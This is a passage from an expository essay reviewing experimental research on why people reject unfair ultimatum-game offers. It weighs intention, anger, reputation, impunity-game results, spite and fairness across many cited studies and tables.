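When the alternative was 5/5, participants refused 52% of offers that they thought a person had chosen and 42.5% of those picked by the computer. Intention therefore made a difference even when the outcomes and alternatives were the same. For the other three alternatives, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the person's offers and the computer's.

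But the alternatives mattered even when the computer chose. Across both kinds of round, participants refused 47% of 8/2 offers when the alternative was 5/5, 39% when it was 2/8, 22% when there was none and 19% when it was 10/0. The pattern was similar in the computer's rounds alone. The Falk–Fischbacher model predicts no such pattern in those rounds, because a person who didn't make the choice has an intention factor of ε whatever the alternative was. By a rough calculation, having the computer choose removed only a third of the gap in refusal rates between the 5/5 game and the game with no alternative.

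This is the most serious objection to interpreting the 2003 results as purely a response to unkindness. Some responders apparently compare what they got with what they might have got, whoever decided. But the experiment may understate the role of intention. Each participant answered 128 offers, switching between the two kinds of round, and may have got into the habit of refusing 8/2 whenever 5/5 appeared beside it. To avoid such carry-over, Falk and colleagues had second players face their game only once, and they found a large effect of intention. A theory based only on the final division can't explain either result, since that division was the same in every 8/2 offer.

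### What the proposer could have done

Responders seem to differ in what they look for. In *How to Model Heterogeneity in Costly Punishment*, Fischbacher, Hertwig and Bruhin (2013) sorted people into four groups by their answers in another set of twelve mini-ultimatum games, then checked these groups against response times. One group quickly accepted any positive offer. Two groups mainly considered whether the offer was unfair (less than the proposer's share) or unkind (less than the alternative), and took longer when they had more to check. The slowest group appeared to consider what they would have offered in the proposer's place.

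A single refusal does not show which group a person belongs to, and it is especially hard to interpret if the observer doesn't know the proposer's options. In Hamburg, 245 people refused 8/2 when the proposer could have offered 5/5, and 152 refused it when the proposer had no choice. At least 93 of the 245 (38%) must therefore have been willing to accept the same split when the proposer had no choice. An observer who took their refusals as a rejection of inequality would wrongly expect them to refuse in that case too.

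A refusal reveals more when the proposer had no choice about the offer. Someone who turns down $2 then must have some reason other than the proposer's unkindness, such as inequity aversion or spite. Someone who accepts $2 when the proposer had no choice, but refuses it when the proposer could have offered $5, is reacting to either the unkindness or the missed $5. An algorithm that assumes the wrong set of possible offers could misread both people's motives.

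Outside the laboratory, the responder may not know the options either. Suppose a clerk at a letting agency offers the tenant from the earlier example $400 of the $1,000 deposit because the agency's rules allow no more. The tenant thinks the clerk could have offered the full amount, and refuses in order to punish what looks like contempt. An observer who knows the rules but not what the tenant believed might conclude that the tenant objects to $400 from anyone. But the tenant might have accepted the offer after seeing the rules, or been angry at the agency that wrote them instead. The clerk could say that the rules allow no more, but clerks who are free to offer more have a reason to say the same.

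## Anger and reputation as explanations of rejection

A responder can refuse the $2 without objecting to an $8–$2 split itself. They may have refused out of anger and would have taken the money on a calmer day. Or they may have wanted a reputation for turning down $2, so that later proposers might offer them more. In either case, an observer learns little from the refusal about how the responder would like people to divide $10.

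Anger overlaps with negative reciprocity, since an angry responder also wants to hit back at the proposer. But a person can calmly decide that unkindness deserves retaliation. In the anger explanation, responders refuse because they are angry, and would accept if they judged the offer the same way but felt no anger.

### Anger as the immediate cause

Pillutla and Murnighan (1996) proposed in *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite* that a responder who knows enough about the deal sees a small offer as unfair, gets angry and then acts out of spite. In their experiment, reported anger predicted refusals better than perceived unfairness did, according to a review in *Frustration and Anger in the Ultimatum Game* (Aina, Battigalli and Gamba, 2020). So if two people agree that $2 is unfair, the angrier one is more likely to refuse it.

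Reports of anger are imperfect evidence. Someone who has decided to refuse may describe themselves as angry to justify refusing. Ormos and Timotity (2023) add that a questionnaire can make the effect of anger look larger than it is if it leaves out the emotions that lead people to return kindness.

Srivastava and colleagues avoided part of this problem by changing what people thought they were angry about. In their experiment, which Pfister and Böhm (2012) summarise in *Responder Feelings in a Three-Player Three-Option Ultimatum Game*, responders who came to believe that an unrelated event had caused their anger refused offers less often than others did. This evidence comes from what people chose, so it is harder to attribute to the questionnaire.

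Anger also fades, and rejections become rarer as it does. Aina and colleagues cite two experiments in which responders accepted more low offers when they had to wait before answering, and a third in which responders rejected more of them under time pressure. A stable preference about the division should not change during a short wait.

Physical measurements seemed to support the same view. Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned responders' brains and linked refusals of unfair offers to activity in the anterior insula, a region that helps process negative emotions. Van 't Wout and colleagues found that skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, was higher when people refused unfair offers than when they accepted them.

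Pfister and Böhm had students imagine a proposer dividing €100 among three people. The student could accept, refuse and take away the proposer's share, or refuse and take away a passive third person's share. Students envied a third person who got more than they did, but they aimed nearly all their refusals at the proposer, and anger helped explain those refusals. Envy rarely led to a costly choice unless there was someone to blame.

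### Frustration and disappointed expectations

Aina and colleagues use a precise motive model of anger, based on a theory by Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith. In this model, a responder's frustration is the gap between what they expected to earn and what they can get by accepting:

F = max(0, expected money − money on offer)

Leaving out a further term for inequity aversion, the responder's utility is

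U = own money − θ × F × proposer's money

where θ measures the person's sensitivity to anger.

Suppose the proposer can offer only $5 or $2, and the responder plans to accept either. If the responder thinks $5 has an 80% chance, they expect $4.40 on average, so an offer of $2 causes a frustration of 2.4. Accepting gives them 2 − (θ × 2.4 × 8) and refusing gives zero, so they refuse if θ is above about 0.10. If they had thought $5 had only a 20% chance, their frustration would be 0.6, and they would refuse only if θ were above about 0.42. The same person can therefore accept $2 where low offers are normal and refuse it where low offers are surprising.

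Once the offer has arrived, this model is the same as the spite model with σ = θF. But before the disappointment, the frustrated responder did not want the proposer to lose money, and presumably will not want that after calming down.

The responder's disappointment also depends on their own plan. Someone who thinks a $5 offer is 80% likely but plans to refuse $2 expects only $4, so the low offer disappoints them less and they will refuse it only if their θ is above 0.125. If their θ is 0.11, they will do the opposite of what they planned, whether that was to accept or refuse. Aina and colleagues assume that people foresee this and choose a plan they will keep to, which here means refusing with some probability.

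The experiment tested the model on 352 students at Bocconi University in Milan. The proposer could choose a fair option, which went through automatically, or make a greedy offer that the responder could refuse. In one version, the fair option paid both players €8. In the other, it paid the proposer €8 and the responder €11, which should make a greedy offer more frustrating. Some responders answered after seeing the greedy offer. Others had to say in advance what they would do if they received one, when nothing had yet disappointed them.

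| When the responder decided | Refused when the fair option paid them €8 | Refused when it paid them €11 |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the greedy offer | 49% | 43% |
| In advance | 27% | 21% |

Responders refused about twice as often when they had actually received the offer, as the model predicts. But this may not hold generally, because Oosterbeek and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the experiments they pooled.

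The extra €3 did not increase refusals, although responders who saw the offer had thought the fair option equally likely in both versions. Aina and colleagues suggest that a greedy offer looks worse when the proposer chose not to offer an exactly equal split, which may have cancelled out the effect of the larger loss.

Expectations predicted refusals. Among those who had seen the greedy offer, people who refused it had given the fair option a 62% chance on average, and people who accepted had given it 42%. But a similar gap (67% against 51%) appeared among those who decided in advance, for whom the model sets frustration at zero. People who think of a fair split as normal may both expect it and insist on it, without getting angry.

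### When responders can tell the proposer what they think

If responders reject offers to express anger, some of them should accept when they can express it without giving up the money. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, tested this with 148 pairs of students dividing $20. In 86 of the pairs, the responder could send the proposer a written message along with the decision. The message could not affect the offer, which the proposer had already made, and the players were anonymous and met only once.

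Responders who could not send messages refused 12 of the 20 offers of $4 or less (60%), while those who could send them refused 6 of 19 (32%). For offers of exactly $4, the same share as $2 out of $10, they refused 7 of 14 without messages and 3 of 15 with them. Of the 19 responders who received low offers and could write, 15 sent a message that independent readers classed as negative. Several took the money while telling the proposer off.

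That is a large effect from a small number of people, and it only just passes a one-sided statistical test. Xiao and Houser also suggest several explanations for it. Writing may have made responders feel better, a rebuke may have been a satisfying punishment, or responders may have wanted to make clear that taking the $4 did not mean accepting an inferior position. Only the first explanation is about releasing anger. In the second, responders are still punishing the proposer but giving up less money to do it, and in the third they are protecting their standing.

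A later study of the prisoner's dilemma helps to choose between these interpretations. Its main finding is in the title, *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*. If people only needed to vent, expressing the emotion in private should also have reduced punishment. It seems to matter that the other player hears the complaint, which fits the second and third interpretations better than the first.

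### How much of the pattern anger explains

People can also refuse unequal offers without much emotion. Civai (2013), in *Rejecting unfairness*, argues that an equal split is a default rule, which people follow unless they have a reason not to. The rule is easy to apply and defend.

In experiments by Civai and her colleagues, participants answered some offers for themselves and some for a third person. They refused about equally often in both cases. They showed more arousal when refusing than when accepting, but only when answering for themselves. The anterior insula was linked to refusals in both cases. In a further study, it responded to unequal splits even when these favoured the participant. Civai concludes that the insula may signal a departure from what people expect. If so, the brain scans of 2003 are weaker evidence for anger than they first appeared.

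But refusing on behalf of a stranger cost the participants nothing, so the experiments show that a rule can produce refusals, not that a rule alone would make someone give up their own $2. Participants also mostly accepted unequal splits that favoured them, which suggests they readily set the rule aside when they stood to gain.

Other measurements cast doubt on anger as the main emotion. Heffner and FeldmanHall (2022, *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions*) used a neural network to estimate what people felt when they punished a proposer. Sadness, disappointment and disgust were the most likely emotions, and anger came fifth. Disappointment fits the frustration model quite well, but sadness is not usually a reason to hurt anyone. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023, *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*) recorded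 responders' facial muscle activity and found that unfair offers made people frown, but frowning did not predict refusal.

*An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* (Gröndal, Ask and Winblad, 2024) used a version of the game designed to provoke people. In it, 143 adults in Sweden saw 30 offers to split 100 kronor (about $10), and the unfair offers came with insults. People who said they were prone to anger refused more often, but the correlation was only 0.27 for offers of 30 or 40 kronor and 0.24 for offers of 10 or 20. Proneness to anger therefore accounts for about 6% or 7% of the variation in refusals. Irritability was not related to refusals.

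Average anger barely rose during the game, from 3.03 to 3.11 on a scale from 2 to 14, which counts against the view that anger drives most refusals. But participants gave the second rating after the game, when refusing might already have calmed them. Pfister and Böhm found that responders generally felt better after a refusal. A rating taken right after each offer would be a better test.

Anger probably causes some refusals, since changing what people blame for their anger, or making them wait, changes how often they refuse. But a particular person who turned down $2 may not have been angry.

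### Reputation as a reason to refuse

Even someone who cares only about money may have good reason to refuse $2 if other people will hear of it. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) showed how this could work in an evolutionary model. Players in the model follow fixed strategies rather than reasoning about reputation, and the strategies that earn more spread through inheritance or imitation.

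A simple version has only two possible offers. With $10 to divide, suppose these are $4 and $2, and each player takes each role once against every opponent. Three strategies matter:

- Lowballers offer $2 and accept $2.
- Pushovers offer $4 but accept $2.
- Insisters offer $4 and refuse $2.

The table shows what each earns from the two games against a given opponent. The figures in brackets are for the case where players learn who accepts low offers, so that those who would normally offer $4 offer these people 50 cents less on average.

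| Player | Against a lowballer | Against a pushover | Against an insister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowballer | $10 ($10) | $12 ($11.50) | $4 ($3.50) |
| Pushover | $8 ($8.50) | $10 ($10) | $10 ($9.50) |
| Insister | $6 ($6.50) | $10 ($10.50) | $10 ($10) |

Without information, pushovers and insisters earn the same from each other, because nobody makes a low offer for the insisters to refuse. When an occasional lowballer appears, a pushover earns $8 against them and an insister only $6, so insisters become rarer. Lowballers then exploit the growing number of pushovers and eventually take over.

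With information, accepting low offers reduces a player's earnings. A pushover now earns $9.50 against an insister, who earns $10.50. Insisters therefore replace pushovers, which leaves lowballers with fewer people to exploit. In a population of only lowballers and insisters, the insisters take over as long as lowballers start below 65%. Small random changes also favour the insisters in the long run.

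Nowak and colleagues then simulated 100 players who could offer or demand any share. Proposers offered the smaller of their usual amount and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted. Occasionally they offered a little less, to see whether the responder would take it. When nobody learned about past deals, offers and demands fell close to zero. As more players learned about each deal, both rose towards one half. This did not require the same two players to meet again, because a responder who accepted a low offer could receive another low offer from someone else.

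The even split depends partly on assuming that players never demand more as responders than they would keep as proposers. Without that assumption, and with full information about responders, evolution leads proposers to offer almost everything. Reputation can therefore explain why refusing $2 is advantageous, but it doesn't by itself explain why people settle near half.

### What people do when others can see

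Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, tested whether people see the advantage of such a reputation. Responders played ten games, each with a different proposer and 10 units of money to divide, and stated the lowest offer they would accept. Proposers could see how the responder had behaved in earlier games in one condition but not in the other.

The average threshold was about 3 units when proposers could not see responders' past behaviour and more than 4 when they could. It changed as soon as the condition did, whichever condition came first. Of the 94 responders, 82% set a higher threshold when their record was visible, and most of the rest hardly changed theirs. *Self regulation in ultimatum bargaining* (Kirk and colleagues, 2011) describes another experiment in which responders accepted 46% of unfair offers when anonymous and 30% when not.

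Many people therefore refuse partly to build a reputation when they can. But a threshold of 3 in the hidden condition means that a typical responder would refuse $2 out of $10 even when no later proposer could know about the refusal. In another experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, proposers whose offer had just been refused raised their next one by 7% of the sum. When responders are anonymous, though, this increase benefits the next responder rather than the one who refused.

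People also refuse in order to change a particular partner's behaviour, and might do the same with an AI system that learns from their answers. In *The Effect of Impression Formation on Rejection in the Ultimatum Game*, Tham, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2021) had 199 people play ten rounds with a supposed partner, actually a computer program that kept offering 200 coins out of 1,000. People refused more often when they thought the partner was choosing each offer as the game went on than when they thought the partner had chosen all ten at the start. Asked afterwards why they had refused, they gave similar average ratings to preventing further unfair offers (2.84 out of 5), retaliating (2.57) and keeping the partner from getting more than the responder (2.64).

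Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, found a more limited effect. They compared how often responders refused $8–$2 splits in anonymous, one-off games and in repeated games where their decisions were announced to other players. Reputation made no significant difference when the proposer could have offered an even split, but it did when the proposer had no alternative. Almost half of responders then refused, far more than in the anonymous game, and they did so most often in the first round with a new partner. Many said they wanted to warn the proposer that they would refuse such a split again.

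This result need not conflict with Fehr and Fischbacher's. Someone whose threshold rises from 3 to 4 refuses an offer of 2 either way, so an experiment in which the only low offer is 2 would miss the change. Many people who care about their reputation would refuse $2 anyway, so the $2 refusal is a poor way to detect that concern.

### Habits from ordinary life

Some researchers think that reputation explains even the anonymous refusals. In ordinary life, people usually meet again or hear about each other, so refusing bad deals tends to benefit them. According to Güney and Newell, Burnham and Johnson argue that participants confuse the laboratory with these more familiar settings. Even when the instructions promise anonymity, people may react to hints that someone is watching. In a different game about sharing money, for example, Haley and Fessler found that people gave more when the computer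 desktop displayed a pair of eyes.

Fehr and Fischbacher reply that their responders clearly understood the difference between the conditions, since they changed their thresholds as soon as the condition changed. They also doubt that evolution would have made people treat every encounter as if it would be repeated. Humans have always dealt with some people they would meet again and others they would not, and anyone who couldn't tell them apart would have lost out.

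The evidence shows that people notice the difference, but not that they fully adjust to it. A person who drops from 4 to 3 might have dropped to zero if they had really felt that nothing would follow from their answer. A weaker version of the habit explanation therefore still fits the evidence, in which people understand the instructions but their feelings don't fully adjust.

Practice should then weaken the habit, as people find that refusing anonymous offers brings them nothing. But experience made no systematic difference in the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled. Fehr and Fischbacher describe experiments in which advice from earlier players made people more willing to punish, and others in which older children punished more readily than younger ones. The older children may have had longer to acquire the habit. The effect of advice is harder to explain as a mistake about anonymity,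 since the earlier players had been through the same game and seem to have been passing on a norm.

### Emotion as commitment

Anger and reputation can both explain the same refusal. The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions such as anger make threats credible. A proposer has good reason to believe a threat to refuse the $2 if the responder would be too angry to take it, but not if the responder cares only about money. If proposers can tell which responders get angry, they will offer them more.

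Suppose proposers offer $4 to people they recognise as quick to anger and $2 to everyone else. A calm responder always gets $2. An angry one refuses $2, so they get $4 when proposers recognise their temper and nothing when they don't. If proposers recognise it more than half the time, the angry responder earns more on average over many games, even though each refusal loses them $2. This is true whether or not they know that their temper raises their offers.

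This only works if anger is visible and hard to fake, and there is some evidence that it is visible. Aina and colleagues describe a study by van Leeuwen and colleagues in which responders who refused low offers showed angry facial expressions. Observers who saw photographs taken before the responders knew anything about the game could also identify better than chance who would refuse. In other experiments, proposers made better offers to people who expressed anger. But Pfister and Böhm note that anger can backfire when the stakes are low and the proposer can deceive the responder.

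In Frank's account, anger is the immediate cause of the refusal, and the benefit of a reputation explains why people are prone to such anger. Biologists call these proximate and ultimate causes. We should then expect some people to refuse even when no one will hear about it, because an emotion that stopped whenever it became unprofitable would not make a threat believable. Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) suggest an explanation of this kind in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, where some people refused even though this neither hurt the proposer nor sent them a message.

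Fehr and Fischbacher doubt that reputation alone can explain why people punish strangers they will never meet again. They favour an explanation in which groups that punished selfish behaviour cooperated better, and their customs spread. Anger could be what makes people refuse under either explanation, so identifying it as the immediate cause doesn't settle how the behaviour evolved.

### Whether anger or reputation is the person's value

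Frank's account does not directly show what the responder values. People like sweet food partly because sugar was once a scarce source of energy, but someone choosing cake is not usually trying to store energy. Similarly, anger may exist because it protected our ancestors' reputations, even if the person who refuses $2 has no interest in being known for refusing.

The difference between a person's own motive and its evolutionary explanation matters for predicting what they will do next. Someone who refuses deliberately to build a reputation should take the $2 when they are sure nobody will find out, but someone whose anger merely evolved for that purpose may still refuse it. An observer who mistook the evolutionary explanation for the person's own motive would expect both to take the money, and could be wrong about the second.

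Responders who deliberately protect their reputation often do so only to get better offers, and would stop being tough if it no longer worked. For some people, refusing bad treatment is part of who they want to be, whether or not it benefits them. Both kinds of responder might say that they refused because they didn't want to be a pushover.

Anger is a more immediate cause of the choice, but it is still a passing emotion. Even if the responder would have accepted after a short wait, that does not necessarily mean that they really valued the money and that anger got in the way. In Xiao and Houser's experiment, one responder took $4 out of $20 but wrote that they would rather get nothing and leave the proposer with a penny. Another who accepted told the proposer, "You are lucky I'm broke!" Both gave in to the money, much as other people give in to anger, and their acceptance alone would not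 have shown an observer what they thought of the offer.

Whether the responder was angry is therefore less informative than whether they would still refuse the $2 once they had calmed down.

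## Experiments that separate the motives

A refusal costs the responder $2 whatever the motive, so researchers separate the motives by changing other parts of the game. They can give the proposer no choice about the split, let the proposer keep the $8 even if the responder refuses, or keep the proposer from learning about the refusal. They can also give the responder $10 to divide and see how much the responder shares. The table shows what someone with only one of the motives would do in each case.

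| Motive | The proposer had no choice | Refusing leaves the proposer's $8 untouched | The same, and the proposer never learns of it | The responder divides $10 as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Gives half if β is above 1/2, otherwise little or nothing |
| Spite | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Gives nothing |
| Negative reciprocity | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | No prediction |
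| Anger | Refuses less often | May refuse | May refuse | No prediction |
| Reputation concern | Refuses if others will hear | Refuses if others will hear | Accepts, if nobody else will hear either | No prediction |

The predictions for anger are vague because researchers use the word in two ways. In the frustration model, an angry responder wants the proposer to have less. If refusing can't reduce the proposer's payoff, accepting is better by exactly $2, however angry the responder is. Other researchers treat anger as an impulse that overrides concern for consequences, and someone acting on that impulse might refuse even when only they lose money.

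In the mini-ultimatum games, responders refused less often when the proposer had no choice, but many still refused, so reciprocity can't be the only motive. The accounts differ more sharply on whether a refusal has to hurt the proposer. Inequity aversion and spite can explain the same refusals, but they also make different predictions about whether the people who refuse will share.

### Whether a refusal has to hurt the proposer

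*Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes an early impunity experiment that Bolton and Zwick published in 1995. Proposers had $4 and chose between an even split and an unequal one, which ranged from $2.20–$1.80 to $3.80–$0.20. Separate groups of ten proposers and ten responders played the ultimatum and impunity versions of the game for ten rounds, and no pair met twice.

Over the last five rounds, 30% of the ultimatum games ended with an unequal offer and an acceptance, which is how players who want only money would behave. All of the impunity games ended that way. Responders even took 20 cents while the proposer kept $3.80. Bolton and Zwick also ran an ultimatum game in which the experimenter could not tell who had done what, and 46% of those games ended that way. Protecting the proposer's money made far more difference than hiding people's choices from the experimenter.

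These percentages depend on both players. The unequal split guaranteed the proposers' money, whereas they would have lost their share of an even split if the responder refused it. According to *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games*, which replicates and varies the game, proposers act as if many responders would refuse an even split, although almost nobody does. The proposers' choices may reflect caution as well as greed. The responders' choices are easier to interpret, since none of them gave up money to refuse an offer when refusing could not hurt the proposer.

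Yamagishi and colleagues got a very different result in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009). In their study, 30% to 40% of responders refused unfair offers in an impunity game, compared with 60% to 70% in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version of the impunity game, where the proposer never learned of the refusal. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* (2009), Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 Japanese students during an impunity game. The students refused about 45% of unfair offers, and the anterior insula was active when they did. Takagishi and colleagues take this activity as a sign of emotion, but Civai's work puts that interpretation in doubt.

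Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, suspected that the private version in the 2009 experiments was not private enough. Responders had handed sealed envelopes to an experimenter or answered on a computer, so they may have felt that somebody knew what they had done.

Ma and colleagues therefore had 427 students in Hefei, China, each draw from a box an envelope containing the rules, an offer and the money offered. In most cases the offer was 2 yuan (about 30 US cents) out of 10. The student went into a cubicle, took the money or left it in the envelope, and dropped the sealed envelope into a ballot box. The supposed proposer kept 8 yuan either way, and the rules stated whether the proposer would learn of a refusal. In some sessions an experimenter stood in the cubicle and watched.

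| Share of students who refused 2 yuan out of 10 | The proposer would learn of it | The proposer would not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| An experimenter watched | 59% | 58% |
| Nobody watched | 53% | 31% |

With either the proposer or the experimenter as an audience, more than half of the students refused the money, which fits a concern for reputation. But 26 of the 83 students with no audience still left the money in the envelope. Ma and colleagues conclude that negative emotions alone can drive refusals. They did not measure the students' emotions, though, and a student might calmly leave the money because they didn't want to think of themselves as someone who would take it.

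The students also answered an unpaid questionnaire about nine possible splits. In the fully private condition, 36% said they would refuse 2 yuan out of 10. But 8% said they would refuse an even split, and 24% said they would refuse 8 yuan out of 10, which favored them. Some of these people may dislike inequality of any kind, and others may not have taken the questions seriously. Ma and colleagues tested whether private refusals were more common than zero. Comparing them with refusals of an even split would have been a stricter test, and would have left fewer refusals to attribute to anger.

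Hiding a refusal from the proposer seems to matter less when the refusal still costs the proposer money. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (2002), in *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior*, had 192 people in Jerusalem and Bonn play eight rounds of an ultimatum game, with a new partner each time. Proposers could offer 5/5 or 8/2. In one version they saw the responder's answer immediately. In the other they saw only their total earnings at the end, so they could work out how often responders had refused, but not who had refused or when.

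Responders often refused even when the proposer could not see it. At first they refused more in the open version, but the rate fell to the hidden version's level as the game went on. Abbink and colleagues explain the early difference by saying that responders build a reputation as a group. An early refusal teaches a proposer to make better offers to the next responder, which is less useful when few rounds remain. If responders had simply enjoyed being seen to punish, the difference should have lasted until the end.

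Some responders seem to feel this duty to the group even when they have to answer without knowing the offer. Güth and Kocher describe one such experiment, in which a few people refused. They seem to have done so mainly because they thought responders should occasionally punish proposers to stop them from exploiting responders.

Buskens and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of the ultimatum and impunity games. Their proposers chose between a 50:50 and an 80:20 split without knowing which game the responder was playing. Unfair offers were therefore about equally common in both games, and proposers can't have intended them differently in one than in the other. Everyone played 48 games in blocks of 12, with random partners. Proposers learned only their total score at the end, so responders couldn't build a reputation or send a message by refusing.

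Responders refused 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger and envy about unfair offers in the impunity game. Even there, anger averaged only 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4.

These figures are hard to reconcile with anger that overrides all thought of consequences, because responders were angrier in the impunity game but refused far less often. They don't count against the frustration model, though, because an angry responder who wants the proposer to lose money would refuse in the ultimatum game but take the money in the impunity game. Buskens and colleagues suggest that the extra anger in the impunity game may come from having no way to punish. A better argument against the frustration model is that frowning did not predict refusal.

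They also recorded a brain signal that appears about 0.3 seconds after an offer and is thought to reflect a mismatch with expectations. In the ultimatum game, unfair offers produced a stronger signal in people whom a separate test had classed as prosocial, and the signal helped predict their refusals. In the impunity game, the signal did not differ between fair and unfair offers, perhaps because responders had already decided to accept any offer.

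### Why the impunity results conflict

Refusals in Buskens and colleagues' impunity game were in effect private, since proposers never learned of a particular refusal. The game's 6.5% refusal rate is therefore best compared with the rates for private refusals in Hefei (31%) and in the 2009 experiments (about 30% to 40%), which were much higher even though the choice was nearly the same.

Yamagishi and colleagues attributed Bolton and Zwick's result to the wording. Bolton and Zwick had asked players to choose between boxes that listed two payments, without mentioning accepting or rejecting. Rejecting an offer can feel like taking a stand, while picking a box with no money in it just looks foolish. But Buskens and colleagues used the words "accept" and "reject" and still saw few refusals, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

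Expectations may also have widened the gap between the games in Bolton and Zwick's experiment. Proposers make more low offers when they have nothing to fear from a refusal, and responders get used to them. A low offer is more surprising in the ultimatum game, where fair offers are common. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining* (2004) found that responders refused more often when they knew the average offer, which shows that people judge an offer partly by what others get. Buskens and colleagues kept offers the same in both games and still found a fivefold difference in refusals, so expectations don't explain that difference either.

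The experiments with many impunity refusals mostly relied on offers that the researchers had selected or made up. Ma and colleagues used no real proposers, and Takagishi and colleagues programmed theirs in advance. Responders who suspect this may refuse less often, because they have less reason to feel insulted by a proposer who may not exist, or more often, because they guess that the researchers want to see whether they will put up with an insult.

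Repetition could matter too, since someone willing to refuse once as a gesture may not want to keep doing it. Most of the students in Hefei made one real decision about 30 cents. Buskens and colleagues' responders played 24 impunity games, alternating with blocks in which refusing did hurt the proposer, which must have made it obvious that refusing in the impunity game didn't. However, Takagishi and colleagues' students refused often over ten rounds, so repetition alone doesn't remove such refusals. The experiments also differ in country and stakes, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

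All the experiments that compared the two games found fewer refusals when the proposer's share was guaranteed. Refusals fell by roughly half in the 2009 experiment and by four fifths in Buskens and colleagues' experiment. A responder who turned down $2 in the ultimatum game would probably have taken it if the proposer had been sure to keep the $8. An observer who explains the refusal as a pure gesture, made without regard to what happens to the proposer, is probably wrong.

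### Whether the people who refuse also share

Someone who wants the proposer to lose the $8 may be defending fairness or may resent other people's gains. If people refuse low offers mainly because they are committed to fairness, they should also be generous when they hold the money.

Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, found that how readily people refused unfair offers was unrelated to how well they treated others in dictator games, trust games and prisoner's dilemmas. The review *Punishment* cites a similar result from Weber and colleagues, who found that free-riders in a public good game punished others as much as contributors did.

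When Yamagishi and colleagues questioned their participants afterwards, the answers suggested that people refuse offers so that the proposer doesn't put them in an inferior position. This motive doesn't fit neatly into the table, because someone who has it need not care how much the proposer earns and might leave the money behind even in a private cubicle.

A missing correlation can also arise when two opposite kinds of people both refuse low offers. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, looked for both kinds among 754 adults in a Spanish city and 623 university students. Each participant divided €20 as dictator and said which ultimatum offers they would refuse. Among the adults, 45% would refuse every offer below half, compared with 19% of the students.

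Among these strict refusers, 70% of the adults and 72% of the students gave away half as dictators, but 17% and 15% gave nothing. People whose gifts fell between nothing and half were the least likely to be strict refusers. A simple correlation between sharing and refusing can hide this pattern, because the most and least generous people behave alike as responders.

The even gifts are stronger evidence against spite than the zero gifts are for it. An inequity-averse person with an α above 2 and a β below 1/2 would also refuse and give nothing, and so might someone who punishes unkindness and otherwise keeps what they can get. The combination is therefore weaker evidence of spite than Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest when they call it an unequivocal symptom, and the 15% to 17% is closer to an upper limit on spite among strict refusers than to an estimate of it.

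Even this limit depends on whether dictator gifts show what people are really like. Interviewers visited the adults at home, which may have made some more generous. Bolton and colleagues describe a $10 dictator game by Hoffman and colleagues in which the experimenter could not know how much each person gave. Two thirds of dictators gave nothing and fewer than 6% gave half. In a more ordinary $10 game, 21% gave nothing and 20% gave half. Bolton and colleagues found no effect of the experimenter's presence in their own experiment and attribute such differences to the way instructions describe the game. Whichever explanation is right, a change in procedure can make many people who seemed fair appear selfish.

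Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, used a different test with 453 adults from the Tokyo suburbs. Each person played the ultimatum game and also watched a dictator divide money with somebody else. The observer could spend their own money to reduce the dictator's earnings by four times as much. Nobody had treated the observer badly, so the researchers reasoned that only a concern for fairness would lead the observer to pay.

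Yamagishi, Li and colleagues also combined people's choices in seven other games into one score for prosocial behaviour, with an average of zero. The table shows each group's mean score. The figure for people who did neither is calculated from the averages they report for the other groups.

| | Paid to punish on someone else's behalf | Did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at least one unfair offer | +0.35 (144 people) | −0.33 (119 people) |
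| Refused none | +0.53 (61 people) | −0.29 (129 people) |

Refusers as a whole scored 0.04, about the same as everyone else, because the scores of the 144 and the 119 nearly cancel out. This could explain why no link appeared in 2012. It also means that a refusal is almost useless for judging whether a stranger is generous, while paying to punish on another person's behalf is quite informative.

Yamagishi, Li and colleagues call the 119 people spiteful punishers. As further evidence, they report that these people expected to be more satisfied than the other refusers did if they exploited a cooperative partner. But the 119 scored almost the same as the 129 who neither refused nor punished, whom nobody calls spiteful. Many of the 119 may be ordinary self-interested people who won't tolerate being treated badly but don't consider the treatment of strangers their business. Their motive would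 then be negative reciprocity, or the concern for status that people described in 2012.

*Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* (Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues, 2015) used impatience to test whether people refuse low offers out of spite or a desire for fairness. In Granada, 713 people chose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later, then played both roles in an ultimatum game. If impatient people refuse low offers because they want fairness in the moment, they should also make fair offers. Instead, the most impatient people offered less than the most patient, by about 4% of the sum, and demanded about 6% more.

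This is what one would expect if the short-lived satisfaction comes from doing better than the other person. Espín and colleagues also considered whether impatient people are just bad at the game, but found that impatient people's expected earnings were hardly any lower. Their partners' expected earnings fell by about 4% of the sum, but that loss follows automatically from low offers and high demands, so it isn't separate evidence that anyone wanted to cause it. The effects are small. The participants also seem to come from the same household survey as Brañas-Garza and colleagues' adults, so the study doesn't independently confirm their result.

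### A model with spite and morality

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe try to explain both kinds of refuser with one utility function. It adds a moral term to the Fehr–Schmidt model:

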